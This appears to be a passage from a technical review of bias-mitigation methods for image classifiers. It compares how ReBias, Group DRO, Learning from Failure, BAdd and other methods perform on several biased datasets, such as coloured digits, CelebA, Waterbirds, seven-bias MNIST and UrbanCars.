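ReBias probably failed on digits more because of the network than because of colour. Bahng and colleagues gave ReBias's second network single-pixel filters, so it could learn colour but not shape. For digits, Lee and colleagues used a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of the first layer connects to every pixel. A perceptron has no filters to shrink, so a second one could learn the shape of the whole digit. Lee and colleagues describe ReBias's second network as having small receptive fields, but don't explain how they combined it with a perceptron.

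ReBias scored 21.6% here with a perceptron. Kim and colleagues measured 62.8%, about three times as high, with a convolutional network on similar digits with the same share of bias-conflicting examples. Tuning doesn't explain the low perceptron score, because *DebiasBench* used a different rule for choosing networks and also found that ReBias scored low on the perceptron, at 18.6% compared with 33.5% for standard training.

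The network trained with ReBias still recognised nearly every digit in its usual colour, so it had become more dependent on colour than the one from standard training, rather than worse in general. A possible explanation is that the second network could learn shape as well as colour, so the penalty discouraged the main network from using either. The main network would then have relied on colour instead of shape, because colour gives the right answer for 99.5% of the training images. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

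HEX kept its accuracy on the usual colours too, which fits the explanation that its grey-level measure removes some information about the digit but leaves the hue. Its scores vary much more than those of ReBias. In *DebiasBench*, HEX scored 40.2% at the same conflicting share, seven points above standard training rather than ten below. At a 5% share it scored 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points.

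Lee and colleagues also ran the nine methods on a small convolutional network, but for that network the later version reports only a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores differ, not which methods did best. They chose the perceptron because its test statistic was larger at three of the five conflicting shares, which they interpret as larger differences between methods. But the test uses only the ranks of the scores, so it cannot measure how large the differences are. With nine methods and five runs each, the statistic cannot exceed 43.5. At a 0.5% share it was 39.4 for the perceptron and 41.4 for the convolutional network, so the methods differed consistently on both.

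The digits column compares reweighting with constraints on features as much as it compares levels of prior knowledge. LNL and EnD were given the true colour of every digit but barely improved on standard training. Both try to change the features that the network learns, as do HEX and ReBias, while the three general-purpose methods give extra weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong.

### Why ReBias does well on gender

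At a 0.5% share, ReBias leads LNL on faces by only 0.4 points, which is weak evidence because ReBias's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The evidence for ReBias is stronger at a 2% share, where it scored 86.3% and standard training scored 81.5%, both with standard deviations below one point. ReBias also did better than LNL (83.9%) and EnD (82.4%), which had the gender labels. On conflicting faces alone, ReBias scored 73.6% and standard training scored 64.3%.

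This is the clearest case so far of a tailored method that helps against a bias it was not built for, but the reason is less clear. Small patches of a face contain evidence of gender, such as make-up, stubble or long hair, so a restricted network could still learn some of the bias. But patches also contain evidence of age, such as wrinkles and grey hair. HEX and SoftCon gained about two points over standard training at the same share. The benchmark does not test whether any of these methods reduced the use of gender in particular.

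On faces, the first network in Learning from Failure learns too much. Lee and colleagues trained the method with the usual ResNet18 as the first network, then replaced that network with much smaller ones and kept ResNet18 as the second. The figures match their results for a 1% conflicting share.

| First network | Accuracy of first network on conflicting validation faces | Unbiased accuracy of second network | Accuracy of second network on conflicting faces |
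| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 74% | 73.4% | 60.7% |
| Four-layer convolutional network | 58% | 80.8% | 64.4% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 57% | 80.5% | 66.6% |

ResNet18 correctly judged the age of most conflicting faces, so its mistakes were a poor guide to which faces conflict. With a smaller first network, Learning from Failure went from five points below standard training to more than two above, and almost matched ReBias's 81.0%. The smaller networks are restricted in a way that doesn't depend on the form of the bias, so some of ReBias's advantage on gender might come from having a weak second network, whatever that network is weak at.

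The results for faces also conflict with the same group's earlier findings. In Lee and colleagues' feature-swapping paper, the method beat standard training by seven points on conflicting faces at a 0.5% share. In the benchmark, it scored 46.8%, two points below standard training. ReBias ranked third of these four methods in the earlier paper, behind Learning from Failure, but first in the benchmark. Rankings on this data set depend on how experimenters train and tune the methods.

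### A suspicious score on Waterbirds

SoftCon almost certainly failed on Waterbirds, although its 78.0% looks like the largest success of any tailored method in the benchmark. About 77% of the birds in the data set are landbirds, so a network that answered "landbird" for every picture would score about 77% on both aligned and conflicting images. SoftCon scored 78% on both. Its unbiased accuracy also stayed between 77.7% and 78.0% at all five conflicting shares, whereas standard training's rose from 64.2% to 79.2%.

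The align-conflict score would favour such a network over standard training. Answering "landbird" every time scores about 77%, while standard training, with 91% accuracy on aligned birds and 37% on conflicting birds, scores 53%. Lee and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy, which would reveal the problem because this network is wrong about every waterbird.

Even the best method classified birds barely better than always giving the same answer would. Its unbiased accuracy was 79.7%, with 20% of the pictures conflicting with the bias. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet18 from scratch on fewer than 5,000 pictures, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' standard training started from a network already trained on ImageNet and averaged 97.3%.

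On Waterbirds, Learning from Failure has the lowest unbiased accuracy of the nine methods, but its accuracy on conflicting birds is 19 points above standard training and 13 above ReBias. It loses 28 points on aligned birds. BiasEnsemble overcorrects further, with 66% accuracy on conflicting birds and about 57% on aligned ones.

Lee and colleagues did use a pretrained network for actions, and most of the differences between methods disappeared. All methods except SoftCon scored within 1.5 points of standard training, and the standard deviations were about that large. On conflicting photographs, Learning from Failure gained only 0.6 points, less than Nam and colleagues or Kim and colleagues had found.

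### When the bias is weaker

Earlier papers had rarely tested conflicting shares above 5%. The table gives unbiased accuracy on digits and faces as the share rises to 20%.

| Data and method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, standard training | 34.6% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Digits, ReBias | 21.6% | 31.0% | 47.0% | 73.2% | 91.7% |
| Digits, Learning from Failure | 62.0% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
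| Digits, BiasEnsemble | 66.7% | 77.9% | 83.0% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| Faces, standard training | 73.5% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
| Faces, ReBias | 76.6% | 81.0% | 86.3% | 91.9% | 96.4% |
| Faces, Learning from Failure | 73.1% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Faces, BiasEnsemble | 69.6% | 79.0% | 80.1% | 79.8% | 89.6% |

On digits, Learning from Failure's 27-point lead over standard training shrinks steadily and becomes a two-point deficit at a 20% share. On faces, it starts level with standard training and ends 12 points behind. At a 20% share, none of the three general-purpose methods beats standard training in unbiased accuracy on digits, faces or birds. On conflicting images alone, which reweighting is supposed to help, all three still do worse than standard training on digits and faces, but Learning from Failure and feature swapping do slightly better on birds.

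The data are still biased at 20%. Standard training does 7 points worse on conflicting digits than on aligned ones, 5 points worse on conflicting faces and 20 points worse on conflicting birds. A debiasing method could still reduce these gaps, but these general-purpose methods mostly don't help. ReBias does keep a one-point lead on faces.

### How biased real data are

This matters most if the biases in ordinary data are weak. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that they usually are, and that they also affect fewer examples than benchmark biases do. They measure the two properties separately. The *magnitude* of a bias is the distance between how common the classes are overall and how common they are among examples with a particular value a of the bias attribute b:

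$$\text{magnitude}(a)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid b=a)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If 98% of green digits are threes and the other nine digits share the rest equally, green has a magnitude of about 3.2. If half are threes, the magnitude is about 0.37.

The *prevalence* of a bias is the share of examples whose value of the bias attribute has a magnitude above some threshold. In the usual benchmarks it is 1, because every colour or background goes with some class. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a collection of photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk of reoffending in COMPAS, a set of criminal records.

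They also prove that a two-valued bias attribute and the class can strongly predict each other only if the attribute's values are about as common as the classes. Suppose half of the people in a collection are men and one picture in twenty shows a skateboard. Even if every skateboarder is a man, only one man in ten has a skateboard, so being a man is weak evidence that the picture contains one. Benchmarks avoid this by matching the group sizes.

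The argument is a convincing warning about benchmarks, but the evidence about real data is limited. It covers only a few pairs of attributes, and one of the two main examples is a table of records rather than a set of images. Kuang and colleagues also acknowledge that CelebA, a real dataset, has the same pattern as the benchmarks when heavy make-up is the label and gender is the bias.

They then trained existing methods on coloured digits with different kinds of bias. The last column of the table shows Learning from Failure with their modification, Debias in Destruction. All figures are averages on a balanced test set.

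| Bias in the training data | Standard training | Learning from Failure | With Debias in Destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every colour predicts a digit 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| One colour predicts a digit 98% of the time | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Every colour predicts a digit 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

When only one colour is biased, most digits are *neutral*, meaning that their colour barely predicts their class. The first network can lower its loss on these digits only by learning shape. Once it has, Learning from Failure gives them almost no weight, as it does with aligned examples. With no bias at all, this lowers the method's score by 24 points.

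Debias in Destruction cuts each image into patches and shuffles them before passing it to the first network. The first network then cannot learn the digit's shape, so it gets the neutral examples wrong and they keep a high weight. The change mostly prevents harm, and the modified method's average accuracy is still slightly below that of standard training when the bias is weak, rare or absent. On examples that conflict with the one biased colour, the modified method does help, with an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 85.2% for standard training and 58.0% for Learning from Failure.

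To use this modification, one must know the intended feature and that shuffling destroys it but spares the bias, without having to know what the bias is. ReBias makes a similar assumption when it limits a network to small patches. The modification also helped on CelebA, where this condition doesn't hold because make-up and hair colour both remain visible in shuffled patches. Adding it to Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6%, compared with 91.5% for Group DRO, which used true gender labels.

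### A newer comparison

*VB-Mitigator*, by Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, compares twelve methods. EnD, SoftCon and Learning from Failure were already in the 2022 benchmark, while BAdd, FLAC and MAVias are newer. The comparison leaves out ReBias and HEX, so it mainly tests whether bias labels help. The data sets are CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the bias; Waterbirds; and UrbanCars, whose car images have two biases, the background and a nearby object. The table gives worst-group accuracy for nine of the methods.

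| Method | Knowledge used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | Labels | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| EnD | Labels | 54.6% | 94.7% | 47.5% |
| Domain Independent | Labels | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd | Labels | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| SoftCon | Network that detects the bias | 34.3% | 47.0% | 34.7% |
| FLAC | Network that detects the bias | 84.3% | 91.1% | 62.6% |
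| Learning from Failure | None | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| MAVias | None; guesses biases from image tags | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |

Domain Independent gives the network a separate final classifier for each value of the bias attribute. BAdd supplies the bias features during training, so the network does not need to learn them. FLAC reduces the information shared between the network's features and those of a second network trained to detect the bias. MAVias uses large pretrained models to list what each picture contains and identify which items are irrelevant to the class, then trains the classifier to rely less on those items.

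The best method with labels beats the best one without them by 4 points on CelebA and 5 on UrbanCars, and trails by 1 on Waterbirds. Labels still help, but the choice of method matters much more, since the best and worst label-based methods differ by 40 points on CelebA and 66 on UrbanCars. FLAC and MAVias score the same on CelebA, so using a network built to detect gender gave no advantage there over inferring the bias.

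Group DRO's results may understate how well it works. Sarridis and colleagues attribute its failure on UrbanCars to the dataset's two simultaneous biases, but it also scored only 48.9% on CelebA, which has one. Sagawa and colleagues got a similarly poor result on CelebA until they stopped training early, so the network Sarridis and colleagues trained probably memorised the rare groups too.

The comparison doesn't include standard training, so it doesn't show how much any method improved accuracy. The methods EnD, Learning from Failure and Debian use quite different techniques, but their accuracies averaged over groups are within 1.5 points of each other on each data set. Perhaps none of them changed the network much. If so, standard training would also get about 94% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and this version of the task would have little bias to correct.

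Sarridis and colleagues developed BAdd, FLAC and MAVias themselves. They tuned the strength of FLAC and MAVias for each data set, while most of the other methods ran with fixed settings, generally those from the original papers. This tuning may explain some of MAVias's lead over Learning from Failure. SoftCon's accuracy averaged over the four groups was 57.2%, and a network that always gives the same answer would get 50%. This poor result is consistent with the suspicion about SoftCon's Waterbirds score in the older benchmark.

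Sarridis and colleagues also tested the methods that need no labels on ImageNet-9, which has nine classes of ordinary photographs and no annotated bias. One of its tests pastes each object onto a random background from another picture. MAVias classified 89.6% of these images correctly, Spectral Decoupling 88.9% and Learning from Failure 81.5%. Spectral Decoupling only adds a penalty for large class scores and doesn't try to find the bias. It was the most accurate on the original photographs, with 98.2%, compared with 96.9% for MAVias and 94.3% for Learning from Failure.

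## Seven biases in one dataset

Group DRO's low score on UrbanCars did not show whether the second bias was the cause. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan studied the effect of several biases more directly in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021). They built a digit dataset with seven biases and used it to compare methods that receive bias labels with methods that do not.

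This is the other dataset called Biased MNIST, and seven-bias MNIST is a clearer name for it. Each image is a 3×3 grid with the digit in one cell and simple shapes, called distractors, in other cells. Seven attributes go along with the digit: background colour, digit colour, digit position, distractor shape, distractor colour, texture type and texture colour. (Multi-bias MNIST, from *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022), also has seven biases, but they are different ones and include added letters and items of clothing.)

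Each attribute has one usual value for each digit. In the training set, the attribute takes that value with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes one of the other nine values. In the test set, that probability is 0.1, so no attribute predicts the digit.

The seven biases are strong in combination, though a single bias this weak would hardly matter. Standard training already did well on colour-biased MNIST with 2% conflicting images, and here 30% of images conflict with each bias. Suppose a classifier ignores the digit's shape and takes a majority vote, counting each of the seven attributes as a vote for the digit it usually accompanies. If the attributes vary independently, this classifier is right for about 98% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. With one attribute left out, it is still right for about 97% of the training images.

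All seven attributes disagree with the label in 0.3⁷ of the images, or about 1 in 4,600. A training set of 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's, would contain about 13 of them.

### How the methods use bias labels

Five of the seven debiasing methods in the comparison need bias labels. The experimenters choose which biases to label, and the methods get no labels for the rest.

*Group reweighting* sorts the training images into groups by class and by the value of every labelled bias. It then divides each image's loss by the number of images in its group. Suppose only background colour has labels and there are 6,000 threes. About 4,200 have the usual background for a three, and about 200 have each of the other nine colours. After the division, the 200 threes on each other colour count as much in total as the 4,200 on the usual one, so the background no longer helps to predict the digit. But each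 of the other six attributes still has its usual value 70% of the time.

Group DRO uses the same groups but concentrates on whichever has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues derive this from the broader aim of doing well on any mixture of the groups that might occur after training. The average loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss of its worst group, so the worst possible mixture contains only that group. In one version, they also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, because small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. With C = 1, a group of 4,200 images gets an extra 0.015 and a group of 200 gets 0.071.

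The number of groups multiplies with every labelled bias. Ten digits and ten background colours make 100 groups, and a second labelled bias makes 1,000. Seven labelled biases make 100 million possible groups, so almost all of them are empty. (Shrestha and colleagues give the number as 10 to the power of the number of labelled biases, which leaves out the ten classes.)

*Learning Not to Learn* (LNL) has no groups. Its extra classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the bias attribute in the usual way, but the method reverses the gradient before it reaches the main network, which therefore minimises roughly

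$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}}$$

The main network learns features that still identify the digit but make the adversary's task harder. A further term pushes the adversary's predictions towards uncertainty. As with the independence penalty in ReBias, this aim conflicts with accuracy, because features that identify a digit also reveal its usual colour.

The other two label-based methods are RUBi and IRM. Shrestha and colleagues gave RUBi's second network the true bias labels as input, instead of having it find the bias in part of the data. IRM looks for features with the same relation to the label in every part of the data, and they used the groups as those parts. That seems a poor choice, because every image in a group has the same class, so there is no relation between features and labels to compare. IRM's results here are therefore weak evidence about the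 method.

The two general-purpose methods are Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, and *spectral decoupling*. Spectral decoupling addresses *gradient starvation*, where a network that can already classify most examples with one feature gets little further training signal. If colour alone gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient on that class's score is only 0.01, and the network learns little about shape from the example. Spectral decoupling adds a penalty on the class scores ŷ:

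$$\mathcal{L}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat y-\gamma\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty pulls the scores towards γ, so it grows when the model becomes very confident using any one feature. This leaves more of the gradient for learning other features.

### Results that reverse between datasets

The table gives unbiased accuracy. On CelebA, the task is to classify hair as blond or non-blond, and the label-based methods received gender labels. On seven-bias MNIST, they received labels for one bias at a time, and their accuracy is averaged over the seven biases. The last column gives results on a test with questions about pictures.

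| Method | Bias labels | CelebA | Seven-bias MNIST | Picture questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
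| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Group DRO scores 8 points higher than standard training on CelebA but 15 points lower on seven-bias MNIST. Learning from Failure scores slightly lower than standard training on CelebA but 15 points higher on seven-bias MNIST. Spectral decoupling matches Group DRO on CelebA without using gender labels, but it doesn't help with the seven biases in MNIST. The MNIST results are averages over three runs, while each method ran only once on the other two datasets, so small differences on those two mean little.

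Learning from Failure may do well on the digits because it gives each image a single weight that can reflect all the biases together. The biased network is likely to fail on an image that conflicts with several of the biases it uses, whichever ones they are. The method still gets more than four in ten test digits wrong.

Group DRO may do so badly in this column because the network compensates for the loss of one bias by relying more on the other six, or because the settings were poor. Group DRO usually needs strong regularisation, but on these digits every method did best with the highest learning rate and the lowest weight decay in a grid of nine combinations. Group size can't explain the result, because with one labelled bias even the smallest groups have about 200 images. The hidden biases alone wouldn't explain it either, since a method that removed one bias and left six should do about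 as well as standard training.

On CelebA, methods that became more accurate on blond people became less accurate on people with other hair colours. Shrestha and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods shift predictions towards one class without learning to recognise hair colour any better. However, unbiased accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points, so accuracy improved more in the rare groups than it fell in the common ones.

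These results compare methods trained with a label for the value of a bias in every image to methods trained with no information about it. None of them uses only the *form* of a bias, such as texture, as ReBias and HEX do. Group DRO uses the labels, so its failure on seven-bias MNIST doesn't show how well a network designed to avoid texture would handle six other biases.

### One labelled bias and six hidden ones

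In the experiment closest to a test of transfer, Shrestha and colleagues label one bias at a time and measure how much the trained network relies on each of the seven. For each attribute, they split the test images into those where it has its usual value for the digit and those where it doesn't. The gap in accuracy between the two sets measures reliance on that attribute. If a network gets 60% of digits right on their usual background colour and 35% right on other colours, the gap for background colour is 25 points.

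For six of the seven attributes, the gap tended to be smaller when the methods had labels for that attribute than when it was hidden. Group reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi had small gaps for the labelled bias but large ones for the hidden biases, so their reduced reliance on the labelled bias didn't carry over to the others. LNL and IRM had similar gaps for labelled and hidden biases, so their labels seem to have had little effect. Learning from Failure had fairly small gaps throughout.

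A network can also have a small gap because it performs poorly on both sets. A network with 27% accuracy overall has less room for a difference between the sets than one with 57%. Group DRO's small gaps are therefore less impressive than those of Learning from Failure, which also had the highest accuracy.

The exception was digit position, which the methods barely used even when it was hidden, with gaps of 2.2 to 8.7 points. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that this was because an ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and has trouble telling where something is in the picture. To check, they added CoordConv layers, which give the network the coordinates of each position, and the gaps rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. The ordinary architecture had protected the network from position bias without labels or a debiasing method. It is the closest thing in the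 study to a remedy based on the form of the bias, although it was not designed as one.

Hidden biases in real data can behave differently because they are often correlated with the labelled one. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) trained Group DRO on CelebA with gender as the only labelled bias. Accuracy also improved for some groups defined by other attributes, which the paper attributes to correlations between attributes, such as gender and beards. In seven-bias MNIST, the attributes are not correlated among images of the same digit. A digit's usual texture is just as likely to appear on an unusual background as on the usual one, so balancing the backgrounds does nothing to balance the textures.

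### Labelling more of the biases

Shrestha and colleagues ranked the seven biases by how much standard training relied on them. They labelled the strongest, distractor shape, then added texture, and continued until all seven had labels. According to the main text, every label-based method was less accurate than standard training throughout, and all except LNL and group reweighting lost accuracy as more biases were labelled. Hidden biases therefore do not seem to be the only problem.

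The appendix to *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* contains exceptions to the first claim, that label-based methods always did worse than standard training. RUBi reached 47.9% and 49.5% in two settings, and group reweighting reached 44.0% with all seven biases labelled, compared with 42.0% for standard training. These scores are below the 56.6% of Learning from Failure, which used no bias labels in training.

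Group sizes help to explain why group reweighting gains so little from labels for all seven attributes. Of 6,000 images of the digit three, about 490 have the usual value for every attribute and form one large group. Most images that conflict with three or more biases are alone in their group. Reweighting can reduce the large group's influence, but it can't give weight to the millions of combinations that never occur. After reweighting, each attribute would still agree with the digit about 59% of the time, compared with 70% before and 10% in balanced data. This slight weakening of the biases is consistent with the two-point gain.

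Group DRO has another problem, because a network can easily memorise a group of one image.

Group DRO can still keep most of its benefit with a moderate number of groups. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave it 64 groups built from inexact attributes. It reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7% when the groups used gender alone and 37.8% for standard training. However, CelebA has 162,770 training images, so the 64 groups contain about 2,500 images each on average.

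### Questions about pictures

The third dataset, GQA-OOD, tests *visual question answering*, where a network receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What colour is the bag?" If most bags in the training data are black, a network can often answer "black" correctly without using the picture. The test separates common answers to each kind of question (the *head*) from rare ones (the *tail*), and the score is the mean of the accuracies on the two groups.

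Nobody can list every bias in such data, so Shrestha and colleagues defined the bias labels in four ways. The simplest marks each example as head or tail. The *global group* is the type of answer, such as an object or a colour. The *answer class* is the answer itself, and the *local group* combines the answer type with the main concept in the question, such as "bag".

| Method | Head or tail (2 groups) | Global group (115) | Answer class (1,833) | Local group (133,328) |
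| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group reweighting | 43.3% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| Group DRO | 46.9% | 10.8% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| RUBi | 44.1% | 5.6% | – | 22.6% |
| LNL | 42.9% | 32.4% | – | 10.7% |
| IRM | 47.2% | 40.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

Group DRO and IRM beat standard training by about two points with two groups, but every method did worse than standard training with the finer labels, often much worse. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that label-based methods can't handle many groups.

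But accuracy doesn't always fall as the number of groups rises. Group DRO and RUBi did worst with 115 groups and better with 133,328. The meaning of the group labels may matter more than their number. Someone answering a question about colour needs to know that the answer is a colour, so the answer type is partly useful information, which a method may remove if it treats the type as a bias. The answer class is an even stranger choice, because it is the label the network has to predict.

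The low scores for label-based methods in the main comparison are averages over these four definitions, three of which would be odd choices in practice. But the head-or-tail label gives the methods the same division that the test uses for scoring. Spectral decoupling also reached 46.9% without bias labels in training, which makes the small gains from the head-or-tail labels less impressive.

### Bias knowledge from the tuning set

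Shrestha and colleagues used some knowledge of the bias to tune every method in the comparison, including the general-purpose ones. They chose each method's settings by its unbiased accuracy on validation images. Learning from Failure, for example, was trained without bias labels, but they still picked the version that was most accurate when the bias didn't help.

To study how much this matters, they defined an accuracy that can give more weight to rare groups or to common ones. If group g makes up a share p_g of the training data and the network's accuracy on it is Acc_g, then

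$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\,\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\,\alpha}}$$

At α = 1 each group counts in proportion to its size, as in an ordinary validation set. At α = 0 all groups count equally, which gives unbiased accuracy. Negative values give more weight to rare groups, and values above 1 exaggerate the training bias.

Suppose one group has 90% of the examples and another has 10%. A network trained with some settings scores 95% on the common group and 40% on the rare one, while other settings give 85% and 80%.

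| Tuning rule | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1 (same bias as training) | 89.5% | 84.5% |
| α = 0 (groups count equally) | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| α = −1 (bias reversed) | 45.5% | 80.5% |

Tuning on ordinary validation data would lead to choosing the first network, while tuning on balanced validation data would lead to choosing the second. This choice provides very little information, but the training set may not contain that information. In the example of Lin and colleagues, no method could tell from the training data which of two features was the bias, but a balanced validation set would identify it.

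Shrestha and colleagues trained each method with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then chose among the results at seven values of α between −1 and 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men depended heavily on this choice for group reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi. For Learning from Failure, the choice strongly affected accuracy on both blond men and everyone else. LNL and IRM were the most stable but did not improve on standard training.

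Nam and colleagues always set the exponent in Learning from Failure's generalised cross-entropy loss to 0.7. With that value on CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other groups, and could not reproduce the published results. An exponent of 0.1, which makes the loss almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy, gave the best unbiased accuracy. A user would need group labels for some images to discover that 0.1 works better.

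Later papers are more open about this kind of knowledge. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) distinguishes between having group labels only for tuning and having none. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) states that its method is tuned on validation images with bias labels, like other methods in its setting.

Tuning can affect rankings even when every method has the same validation data. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) compared algorithms for reducing unfair treatment of groups and found that most can reach similar results if researchers can freely optimise the settings. Shrestha and colleagues used the same networks and the same kind of search for every method, which makes their comparison fairer than most. But their grid of settings was coarse, and on the picture questions they searched with only 10% of the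 data. Some of the large differences between methods may therefore come from how well the grid suited each one.

### Later methods for several labelled biases

Shrestha and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on methods that don't need bias labels, because labels are costly and label-based methods did worse on their harder datasets. *BAdd* (2024) can be read as a reply, since it presents a label-based method that handles several biases without multiplying the number of groups.

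During training, BAdd combines the network's own features with features that represent the biases. If an image has the usual colours for its digit, the added features point to the right class, so the loss is low. When the colours are misleading, the network has to identify the digit from its shape. A second bias requires another set of features, whereas a method that divides the data into groups would need ten times as many groups.

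On digits where both the foreground and background colours are biased, BAdd beat the next-best method by 8 points when each colour matched its digit 90% of the time, 23 points at 95% and 27.5 points at 99%. Its advantage was smaller on CelebA, with gender as the label and two other attributes as biases: 3.5 and 5.5 points on images that conflicted with each bias, and 1.1 and 2.1 points in unbiased accuracy. BAdd also did well on the two biases of UrbanCars in a comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, who developed BAdd.

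These results are good evidence against the broad claim that label-based methods can't handle more than one bias. They don't directly overturn the results on seven-bias MNIST, because *BAdd* did not include that dataset and tested at most two biases at once. Two strong biases at 99% are also a different problem from seven at 70%.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, take a similar approach with an extra stage. They train one encoder for each labelled bias and add its features b_j to the main features h, with weights α_j that sum to 1:

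$$h'=h+\sum_j \alpha_j b_j$$

A bias gets more weight if its features point in nearly the same direction as the image's main features. If the similarity to the main features is 0.8 for one bias and 0.2 for another, the weights are about 0.65 and 0.35. After this stage, the method drops the added features from the classifier's input and trains the network a little longer. It keeps the part of each bias vector perpendicular to h and penalises the network if moving h in that direction would change the loss.

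Dwivedi and colleagues report gains of up to 8% in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods. The final network classifies new images without bias labels, but training it requires a label for every bias it is meant to ignore. Like BAdd, the method offers a way to handle many known biases, but it is unclear what happens to unlabelled ones.

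## Removing one shortcut while others remain

Shrestha and colleagues found that several methods given labels for one bias still relied heavily on the six unlabelled biases. Removing one shortcut can also make the remaining shortcuts cause more errors than they do under standard training. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and named it after the arcade game.

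### Cars with two misleading cues

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a smaller object onto each photographed background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% are next to an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, next to a cow or a horse. The two biases are independent within each class, so 4.75% of the 8,000 training images have only an unusual background, another 4.75% have only an unusual object, and 0.25%, or 20 images, have both.

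Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect cars for which both cues are unusual, so Li and colleagues also measured each bias separately. They calculated how many percentage points a network's accuracy drops, compared with its accuracy on the training mix of groups, when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are.

| Method | Bias labels in training | Accuracy on training mix | Loss, unusual background | Loss, unusual object | Loss, both unusual |
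| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, after one pass | None | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two passes | None | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

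When trained with background labels, Group DRO loses much less accuracy than standard training on unusual backgrounds but more than twice as much on unusual objects. With object labels, the reverse happens. The three other label-based methods in the comparison show the same pattern. One of them discards images until all groups are the same size, and with object labels alone it loses 60.2 points on unusual backgrounds, about four times as much as standard training.

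However, the last column improves in every row, so a researcher who looked only at cars with two unusual cues would conclude that every method had helped.

The methods without labels have a different problem when there are two biases, because a network can't learn both first. Just Train Twice trains a standard network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the data, a standard network's answers matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The bias that Just Train Twice removes therefore depends on when the first network stops training, because mistakes after one pass mainly identify images with unusual backgrounds, while mistakes after two passes are better at identifying those with unusual objects.

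Adding a second biased network doesn't solve this. In the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), a version of Learning from Failure with two biased networks lost 15.6 points of accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds, 12.7 on images with unusual objects and 71.2 on images with both. Each drop was slightly larger than with standard training.

### A watermark that means "carton"

ImageNet has a shortcut that nobody added on purpose. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, that gives the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has such a watermark, and ResNet-50 gets only 48% of them right, compared with 76% of all validation images.

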